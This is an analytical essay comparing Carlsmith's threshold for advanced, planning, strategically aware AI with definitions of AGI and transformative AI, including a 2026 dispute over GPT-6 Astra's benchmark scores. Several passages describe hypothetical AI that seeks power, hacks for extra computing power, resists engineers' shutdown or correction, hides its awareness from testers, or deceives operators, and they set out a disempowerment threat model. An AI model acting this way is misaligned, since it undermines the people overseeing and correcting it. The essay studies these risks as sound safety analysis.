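# How the agentic-AI threshold compares with AGI, transformative AI and the capability thresholds of AI developers

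## The agentic-AI threshold and the six-premise argument it serves

Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI usually depend on a threshold, a kind of system whose arrival would change what can go wrong. Some writers set the threshold at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Others set it at transformative AI, which brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or at AI that automates the work of science and technology. The companies that build the most capable models set their own thresholds in published policies that tie safeguards to stated capabilities.

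Joseph Carlsmith defines a further threshold in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a research and grant-making organisation. He asks whether AI systems that humans have lost control over could permanently disempower humanity. His answer depends on systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), and a system reaches the APS threshold when it has all three properties. He argues in six premises that such systems could lead to an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Whether another threshold could replace the APS threshold depends on what the three properties require and on their role in the six premises.

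### Advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done very well, confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. He does not require superiority in every strategically important domain, so a system that was superb at hacking and mediocre at everything else could qualify. But the system must come close to fully automating the tasks, which excludes a program that only makes a human expert faster.

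A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's central example is human planning, as when someone plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. People doing this use a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and choose actions whose outcomes rate highly on some criteria. A system can use any algorithm, as long as what it does is close enough to this that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it does exactly this.

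An agentic planner, in Carlsmith's sense, need not contain an explicit objective function, maximise expected utility or plan in all circumstances. Its goals need not be simple, long-term or constant. A system still counts if it plans only when given a task, and only to take a single action. Carlsmith therefore includes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays Go, and MuZero, a later program that learns a model of a game (chess, Go, shogi or an Atari title) and uses it to plan its moves. He also includes various self-driving cars, but not thermostats, forest fires or balls rolling downhill. He is undecided about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft with complex and flexible tactics, because he cannot tell whether anything in it represents the long-term consequences of its moves.

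Carlsmith's definition departs from ordinary usage in two of his cases. A language model that writes an excellent business plan when prompted has generated a plan without planning, unless it chose those words to promote some objective of its own. A system that can act on the world only by answering questions can still be an agent, because having a narrow range of options does not determine how it chooses among them. Both cases depend on how the system selects its output, which makes the property hard to observe. Carlsmith says that the outputs of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, need not reveal whether anything like planning produced them, and he never assumes that outsiders can easily tell.

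Strategic awareness also requires the system's models to be broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the models would let the system answer certain questions about as well as humans can, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because it models only the Go board, and MuZero fails because it models only games. Self-driving cars fail too, as far as he can judge, since they seem to combine a fairly limited map with short-term predictions about traffic. A language model might have absorbed a sophisticated picture of human institutions from its training text, but it counts as strategically aware only if it uses that picture in making plans.

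A single APS system can have many parts. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One program predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans that the first will score highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further programs. The combined system pursues higher earnings within the bounds of law and ethics, which no single component does, and it plans with strategic awareness. Humans could perform some of the steps, which might provide a useful check, but Carlsmith adds that the system still counts as APS if their steps do not constrain its overall behaviour.

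### What each property does in the argument

In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk given in March 2022, Carlsmith explains why the threshold includes each property. Advanced capability makes a system powerful enough to be dangerous if it goes wrong. Agentic planning and strategic awareness are included because the reason for expecting a system to seek power depends on them.

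That reason is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with a very wide range of goals have reason to acquire power, because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith's version, which is limited to APS systems, holds that if such a system misbehaves by planning strategically towards problematic objectives, we should expect by default that some of its misbehaviour will be unintended power-seeking. He illustrates the difference between power-seeking and other misbehaviour with a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. The harm may be serious, but it stays limited as long as the system does nothing to increase or protect its control. A system that hacked into extra computers to improve its routing, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid, would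 be a different kind of problem, because it would be working against the people trying to fix it.

Both planning and awareness are necessary for this step. A system with no objectives has no reason to seek power, and a planner that models only the Go board cannot recognise that more computing power would help. Carlsmith offers modest evidence from actual systems. OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for finding the others, and the agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps. The incentive to control resources evidently appeared without anyone rewarding it directly. But the setting was a simple game, nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour, and Carlsmith doubts how much planning to attribute to the agents.

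He also treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. Training might produce a strategically aware planner that never considers plans involving illicit power, even when those plans would serve its flawed goals. He does not rule this out, but he thinks it would be delicate to achieve, since the system would have to keep passing over options that are useful according to its own models.

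There are good grounds for keeping Carlsmith's three conditions separate. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that superintelligence brings strategic awareness with it, because a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy would be able to model power accurately. That is plausible for those tasks, but a system can also meet Carlsmith's first condition through engineering or protein research, which doesn't obviously require a model of who holds power over whom. Even a system with a superb model of politics meets the third condition only if it uses that model in its own planning. We can therefore expect to learn less about a system from thresholds that mention only ability than from Carlsmith's.

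Restating the conditions can change them unnoticed. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, summarises the preconditions of the same argument as capability, goal-directedness and situational awareness. Her capable systems perform many important tasks at or above human level, whereas Carlsmith's must outperform the best humans on some set of tasks. Her goal-directed systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, which he does not require. Her third condition, situational awareness, is that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. This is narrower than Carlsmith's strategic awareness, because a system could know both things and still have a poor grasp of what would result from controlling a data centre or a government. Evidence of situational awareness is therefore only partial evidence of strategic awareness.

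Carlsmith has since tightened the conditions. In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, he concedes that he had left instrumental convergence too amorphous in some of his earlier work. Planning and awareness now belong to a set of "agency prerequisites", which also require that plans drive the system's behaviour and that the behaviour stays coherent long enough to carry out a plan. He adds prerequisites about motivation: the system must care at least a little about consequences in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from stolen computing power. The system must also prefer seeking power to its best alternative, given its chances of success, its view of failure and its inhibitions about the steps involved.

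On this later account, a system could meet the 2021 definition of an APS system and still have no sufficient reason to seek power. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that the AI systems of the time lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, but by 2025 he thought that existing AI agents already met many of the agency and motivation prerequisites.

### The six premises and their probabilities

The 2021 argument covers the period up to 2070. Each premise is conditional on those before it, so Carlsmith can multiply his credences, or subjective probabilities. The last column of the table below gives the running product.

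| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in such ways with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 13.5% |
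| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The first premise is about feasibility, so it can be true before anyone deploys an APS system. Carlsmith's 65 percent is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by work at Open Philanthropy and by estimates for other milestones. He says readers can use a different milestone if they prefer, but substituting one is not straightforward because the later premises are also about APS systems.

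Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in the second premise. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables even though nobody wants the flammability. Similarly, there could be incentives to build APS systems because their properties are useful in themselves, because the most efficient training methods produce those properties, or because they emerge as by-products of sophistication. He gives most weight to usefulness. The 20 percent probability he leaves for the premise being false mainly covers the possibility that modular or specialised systems, which do not add up to an APS system, will do the work just as well. He is wary of his own intuition here, because claims that a task must need some human faculty have a poor record in AI.

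The third premise is that APS systems that don't seek power in misaligned ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but that someone would still be tempted to deploy. Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives rather than its competence. An employee who cleverly steals from the company is misaligned, but one who gives a bad presentation is not. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power in a misaligned way under any physically possible circumstances. But the premise covers only the inputs a system will actually receive, and designers can restrict those inputs, limit the system's abilities and monitor what it does. He gives the premise 40 percent because he doubts both that safe systems will be very hard to build under these conditions and that they will be much harder to build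 than unsafe ones that still tempt someone to deploy them.

If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith thinks harmful deployment becomes likely, since many actors with varying degrees of caution will be able to use these systems. But he also expects smaller failures to serve as warnings first, and strong incentives to avoid mistakes costing a trillion dollars, about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina. The fifth premise is a large step further, because a system that outperforms the best individual workers does not necessarily outperform human institutions equipped with the best technology, including AI that works as intended. Humanity might contain the failures and correct them. Carlsmith discusses the sixth premise only briefly. His 5 percent doubt about it leaves room for the view that a future run by such systems might turn out well.

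Multiplying the credences gives 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith reports as about 5. This is a lower bound in that it omits power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit the premises, including some that involve systems short of the APS threshold. He would add a percentage point or two for these. Using low estimates for every premise gives a total of about 1 percent, and using high estimates gives about 40 percent. His central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

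One worry about such calculations is that an author who dislikes extreme probabilities can lower the total just by adding premises. Carlsmith therefore recast the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65 percent); the dangerous ones are much easier to build than the safe ones, yet attractive to deploy (35 percent); and they disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20 percent). The result, 4.6 percent, agrees with the six-premise total. This gives limited reassurance about the arithmetic, since Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and had grown used to thinking in six steps by the time he recast the argument.

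Carlsmith has since raised his estimate. In the March 2022 talk he put the total above 10 percent and said he had become more worried, especially about premises two to five, but he gave no new figures for them. A note he added to the report that May repeats the total. If the first and last premises kept their original probabilities, the joint probability of the middle four would have had to rise from 8.3 percent to at least 16 percent, so the revision is substantial. It mostly concerns the premises that follow the arrival of APS systems, which a change of threshold would also affect.

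### How high the threshold sits

Carlsmith thinks his capability condition does not require AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He sets aside transformative AI because such a transformation is the result he is trying to forecast, not its cause. If he had to choose a more exact threshold, he would favour a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he does not believe the danger depends on reaching it.

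Carlsmith deliberately sets a low bar, saying that he errs on the side of "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for riskiness. His definition includes some systems that might not be especially threatening, even in large numbers, and he asks readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities. He has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists. Even "necessary" applies only loosely, because he allows that systems outside the definition could also seek power. Crossing the APS threshold is thus a reason to take the remaining premises seriously, but it does not show that they are true.

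Carlsmith also admits that the condition is imprecise. Which skills confer power, and how much, changes with technology and society. Hacking skill, for example, confers less power in a world with excellent defences. He accepts this imprecision because he thinks the discussion does not depend heavily on the details, and he invites anyone who wants a sharper definition to use one.

His tolerance applies to the capability condition, but he is much less relaxed about the other two, planning and awareness. He lists confusion about agency and related concepts among the most likely ways for arguments of this type to mislead. The definitions of planning and awareness are supposed to support the prediction that a system will seek power if it is planning towards bad objectives, power would help, and its models allow it to recognize this. Someone might show that a system plans in a weak sense and then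 draw a conclusion that follows only if it plans in a strong sense. The danger is greatest for systems near the threshold, which meet a loose definition of "planning" or "awareness" but not a strict one.

### Questions for comparing other thresholds

Six questions bring out what matters when another threshold competes with this one. The APS threshold answers them as follows.

1. Does the threshold measure ability, use or effect? The APS threshold measures what a system can do and how it chooses its actions. Deployment enters the argument only at the fourth premise, and large effects on the world come with it.

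2. How broad is the bar, and how high? It is narrow and high. One set of tasks is enough, provided that those tasks confer power and that the system beats the best humans at them. A threshold that asks for average human performance on nearly everything is broader and lower, so neither of the two automatically implies the other.

3. Does it require planning? The APS threshold does, in the sense that plans must guide what the system does. The ability to write a plan on request does not meet it.

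4. Does it require strategic awareness? Again the APS threshold does. Of all its conditions this is the easiest for another definition to omit, because a list of tasks can be long and demanding without mentioning what a system understands about power.

5. Does it judge one system or a collection? Carlsmith accepts either, as long as the parts together plan with strategic awareness. A group of separate programs that between them automate a whole industry, but have no common objective and no shared plan, could satisfy a threshold about automation while no APS system existed.

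6. Can anyone test for it before harm occurs? In principle yes, since none of the three properties consists in damage. Comparing a system with human experts is a familiar kind of test. Planning and awareness are harder to establish, because two systems can produce the same text by different processes, and because a system that did understand its situation might have reason to hide the fact from its testers.

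## Artificial general intelligence compared with the agentic-AI threshold

People use "AGI" for several thresholds, some much more demanding than others. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from human-like flexibility and reliability to beating the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Carlsmith observes that some people use the term for a human-like ability to learn, and others for little more than "the big AI thing". Whether AGI would meet the APS threshold depends on the definition of AGI, so it helps to compare four definitions that measure different things.

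### What four definitions require

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Our principles* (2026), by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, restates its mission without offering a new definition. The charter's definition implies planning because of the work it covers. Launching a product, running a research project or managing a building site takes months of choosing actions for their consequences, and a system that outperformed humans at most paid work would have to do a good deal of this. The word "autonomous" does not imply planning by itself, since a dishwasher also works without supervision. The definition implies strategic awareness less clearly, because "most" work could leave out the few jobs that involve political or military power.

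*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written at Google DeepMind, reviews nine definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, and concludes that a good definition should measure what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether it has been deployed. The paper proposes five levels of performance. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A system is general at a given level if it reaches that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones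 such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The paper matches OpenAI's definition to Virtuoso AGI and many others to Competent AGI.

None of these levels requires planning. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, on a six-step scale of how people choose to use a system, from a human doing everything to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomous uses practical, and Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to become practical at about the Virtuoso level. But a developer could build an AGI and never let it act alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates rival definitions of AGI against a set of criteria, scores the scheme highly for being explicit about this. Autonomy in this sense also differs from Carlsmith's agentic planning, which concerns how a system selects its outputs, so a system can plan even when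 a human approves every step.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on over a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each of ten domains makes up 10 percent of the score, and a score of 100 percent counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

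| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Planning is worth one of the hundred points and counts as part of on-the-spot reasoning. In the sample question, the system must plan a fourteen-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik that fits the available direct flights and the dates when a friend is in Bucharest. GPT-5 earned the point. Solving such a puzzle shows only that a system can produce a plan on request, and Carlsmith requires more than that. Strategic awareness has no points of its own. The nearest items test knowledge of societies and institutions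 and the ability to work out what other people believe, but a system could pass them without using that knowledge to choose its own actions.

Carlsmith prefers to read "human-level AI" as unaided machines doing roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, rather than as a single system that is as intelligent as a human in some general sense or can do whatever a given human can do. A large collection of specialised programs could therefore satisfy his reading. Hendrycks and colleagues call something very similar "replacement AI", which they distinguish from AGI because replacement AI includes physical work and depends on cost. Carlsmith's reading comes closer than the other three definitions to implying planning and strategic awareness. "Roughly any task" includes running an election campaign or a war, and machines that did these unaided would have to behave very much like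 planners that understand power.

| Definition | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Implied, because much paid work consists of long projects | Weakly implied, because "most" work can omit strategy and politics |
| Morris and colleagues | Absent; autonomy has a separate scale | Absent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Absent, apart from one point for planning puzzles | Absent, apart from points for related knowledge |
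| Carlsmith's preferred reading | Strongly implied by "roughly any task" | Strongly implied, because those tasks include politics and war |

### A question-answerer that pursues nothing

Suppose a company builds a system that answers any written question as well as someone at the 90th percentile of the relevant profession. It drafts contracts, interprets case notes and, if a client asks, writes a plan for taking over a rival firm. It does not choose its words for their effect on the world, and it has no goal for what the client does next. If it can also learn new skills from what people tell it, there is a strong case that it is an Expert AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale. But it is not an APS system, because it writes plans without pursuing any objective.

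The example also falls short on ability, since an APS system must beat the best humans at something that confers power, and the 90th percentile is well below them. Even the 99th percentile can leave thousands of people above it, since the top 1 percent of a profession of a million people is ten thousand people. A general system may be better at some tasks than it is overall, so a Virtuoso AGI might well beat the best humans at hacking or engineering, but the definition does not guarantee it. Hendrycks and colleagues set a still lower bar, the ability of a well-educated adult.

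Carlsmith's account makes it hard to be confident that any real system is a pure question-answerer. He points out that a system that can only answer questions may still be an agent, and that planning could help it answer them. A system that predicts events or gathers information might do better if it planned which data to look for and which lines of reasoning to follow. He suggests that training a system hard enough on a task as innocuous as predicting text could produce internal planning that its designers neither expected nor noticed. The example therefore shows that a system could in principle be an AGI without meeting the agentic-AI threshold. To know whether a given AGI falls on the harmless side, its developers would need evidence about how it arrives at its answers as well as their quality.

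### A specialist in hacking and persuasion

The opposite case is a system that is better than every human at hacking and persuasion but does most other work badly. It plans its intrusions using an accurate picture of who controls which machines, what it could do with more computing power and who could switch it off. Together, these abilities make it an APS system. It falls far short of OpenAI's threshold, because hacking and persuasion are a small part of economically valuable work, and it is even further from Carlsmith's preferred reading.

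It could also do poorly on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. If it works only with text, it loses all 20 points for vision and hearing and the 8 points of working memory that involve sounds or images, so it can score at most 72 percent, however dangerous it is. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that the scale measures danger. They list several kinds of strategically important AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "cyberwarfare AI", which designs and carries out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, and "self-sustaining AI", which acquires resources and defends its own existence.

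Morris and colleagues' scale classes the specialist as a narrow system, along with AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. These systems are very different for the purposes of the risk argument, because AlphaFold does not plan, AlphaGo plans only within a board game, and the specialist plans in the real world. *Defining AI Agents* relays a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who consider a simple division into narrow and general too coarse and propose five degrees of generality for AI agents.

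Even a system this lopsided would need some breadth of knowledge, so the gap between the two thresholds is narrower than their definitions suggest. A system that persuades people needs language, general knowledge and some grasp of what people believe. Strategic awareness also requires a fair amount of knowledge about institutions, because the system must be able to represent the results of gaining power. The gap remains, though, because a system can know how hospitals and law courts work without being able to do the work of a nurse or a judge.

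### Whether competence at long tasks brings planning with it

Someone who accepts that the question-answerer is possible may still say that no useful AGI will look like that, because anything able to do long and varied work must plan. Carlsmith makes much of the argument for this view. Selling products, running experiments and winning elections all take place in complicated settings that offer few chances for trial and error. Choosing actions by modelling their consequences is a powerful and general way to succeed in such settings, and a system that could not do it would be severely limited. Training may also favor planning agents. If most useful tasks come with little data, the cheapest way to automate them may be to train agents that broadly understand how the world works and then adapt them to each job. Training on internet text also does little to keep a system ignorant of its strategic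 position.

The reply succeeds only if the definition of AGI includes long tasks in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI's definition includes them, at least by implication. The test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues consists mostly of short exercises, so a system could score 100 percent without ever having carried out a project.

It must also be true that nothing simpler than planning can do the job. Carlsmith's caution about inferring a human faculty from a task applies here. The coding and driving programs of 2021 showed no clear sign of high-level planning or a broad understanding of what was going on, though people might once have expected writing complex code to require the first and driving to require the second. Evolution shaped human minds under constraints that do not apply to machines, so the way humans do a job is an uncertain guide to how a machine must do it.

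The AI system must also do the planning itself. If a human manager sets the goals, divides the work and decides what happens next, the software can contribute to a year-long project without planning any of it. Carlsmith expects efficiency to favour removing such people as machines become faster, which would strengthen the reply over time. However, that is a forecast about how firms will behave, not part of any definition of AGI.

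Even if all this holds, it supports planning more strongly than strategic awareness. A system could spend a week reorganising a large body of code, planning many steps ahead, with a model of the world limited to the code and its tests. Its planning would involve awareness of power only if the work involved people and institutions and the system used what it knew about them to plan. OpenAI's definition and Carlsmith's preferred reading both make this likely. The reply is therefore a good reason to expect that AGI in these demanding senses will usually arrive together with APS systems, but this is an empirical generalisation that may have exceptions.

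### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 tested in practice how usable the AGI threshold is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived.

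Much of the argument concerned one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the agent has to discover the rules and the goal and then plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit organisation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to a task and manages what the model remembers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which lets any model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less,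 at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The outlet also corrected a widespread comparison, which it had repeated itself, between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that preserving reasoning and compressing conversations greatly improved Sol's results. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the software project's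 harness, compared with 30.16 percent without it. The developers are describing their own product, but if the claim holds up, Astra is not the only model with a near-perfect score.

Both of ARC Prize's figures are sound, but the Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter is better for finding out what a complete system can do. Carlsmith's threshold applies to complete systems, however many parts they have, so the memory software counts as part of the system.

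ARC Prize did not take either score as proof of AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, needing fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. But the games differ from the real world because they are bounded and deterministic and have closed goals, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports from the foundation's analysis.

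Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, made a similar objection on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive and a genuine advance by several accounts, but he expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how it worked. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he replied to Huang that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Their list is one proposal among many, but it gives people a way to check a claim of AGI.

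In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. The company had published a great deal about Astra's performance on puzzles, mathematics and computer use, but no result on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, which bore most directly on that definition.

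Huang and Marcus could agree on every number in this dispute and still disagree about AGI, because they had not agreed on what would count as AGI. Choosing a published definition only partly solves this. Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark and leave open what proportion of tasks a general system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. A company that tied its precautions to "AGI" without further detail could argue for a long time about whether it had reached AGI.

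Carlsmith's threshold is also imprecise, but applying it requires different evidence. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models, wrote their mechanics down as logical rules and used its own shorthand to track them. This looks like model-based planning, in the sense that Carlsmith counts MuZero as a planner. It provides almost no evidence about strategic awareness, because the models describe games. The result is therefore more informative about agentic planning, one of the three APS properties, than about AGI, which people cited it as evidence for, although Marcus is right that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is outside such settings.

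### Choosing one level to plan for

A developer can avoid the argument over what "AGI" means by choosing a capability level to prepare for. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind do this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They plan for the fourth of the five levels, Virtuoso AGI, which they call Exceptional AGI. A system at this level matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

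The choice fits the reasoning of Morris and colleagues, who expect many concerns about existential risk to emerge at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. They suggest that a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal. They also expect full autonomy to become practical at these levels, with misalignment among the risks it introduces. But the example assumes that the system pursues a goal and would use deception to achieve it, and a performance percentile doesn't establish either. The Virtuoso level is also a poor indicator of danger from the hacking specialist, which could become dangerous while its general performance was still far below the 99th percentile. A developer worried about such a system needs separate thresholds for the abilities that make it dangerous.

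## Transformative AI: a threshold defined by effects

"Transformative AI" is defined by how much it changes the world, whereas the definitions of AGI above mostly describe what a machine can do. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defines it as AI that causes a transition on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions or larger, and leaves open what kind of machine that would be. He set out the term for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to judge how important AI might be as a cause to fund. He looked for the most significant developments in history and chose these two revolutions, which he believes permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

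### Karnofsky's definition and its successors

Karnofsky recognised that this short definition leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed one. AI meets it by fitting at least one of three descriptions:

- **Scientific work.** AI systems could do everything human scientists must do, without human help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky later built a separate threshold, PASTA, around the automation of science.
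- **Jobs and wages.** AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- **AI-centred technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar could become advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thinks anything that meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one. He used the detailed definition when he forecast at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

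Most readers imagined transformative AI as a smaller change than Open Philanthropy meant. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) suspects this is partly because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

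Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions and found them all somewhat ambiguous. One, for example, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what counts as radical. They propose three grades of transformation, all of which involve change that no motivated group could reverse in practice. AI would be narrowly transformative if it affected one domain as much as nuclear weapons affected relations between great powers, while leaving much of economic life alone. It would be transformative if its effects were on the scale of electricity's, and radically transformative only if it changed society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's threshold corresponds to this highest grade, so people who call AI "transformative" in the middle sense are claiming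 much less than he was.

Forecasters wanted a threshold that was easier to measure. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, set it at AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output has been growing at about 3 percent a year, so her threshold is about 30 percent, which would double the economy in under three years instead of about 23.

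In Cotra's model, the probability of transformative AI by 2070 was more than 65 percent. Carlsmith cites this figure alongside his own estimate of 65 percent for APS systems, although the two estimates are for different thresholds.

### Ability, adoption and the date of the change

The APS threshold depends on a system's own properties, so a system could cross it as soon as its training ended. Several definitions of transformative AI also depend on how people then use the system. Others avoid this by assuming that people adopt it. For example, Epoch, which studies trends in AI, asks whether AI would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely", according to a review of definitions by Convergence Analysis, which studies scenarios for advanced AI.

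| Version | Depends on actual adoption? | When someone could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short definition | Yes | During or after the transition |
| Karnofsky, scientific work | Partly | Tests could show the ability early, but only history could show the technology's importance |
| Karnofsky, jobs and wages | No | Before deployment, by testing ability and cost |
| Karnofsky, AI-centred technology | Yes | During or after the transition |
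| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | Yes | As AI replaces human workers |
| Cotra and Epoch | No, they assume it | Beforehand only by estimate |

Assuming that a system will be adopted avoids the wait to see its effects, but it means estimating those effects instead of observing them. An economist who claims that a system would multiply growth by ten has to work out how firms would reorganise around it and which tasks would still limit production. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that nobody can be certain in advance which AI systems belong in which of their grades, because the grades refer to changes in society rather than particular technologies.

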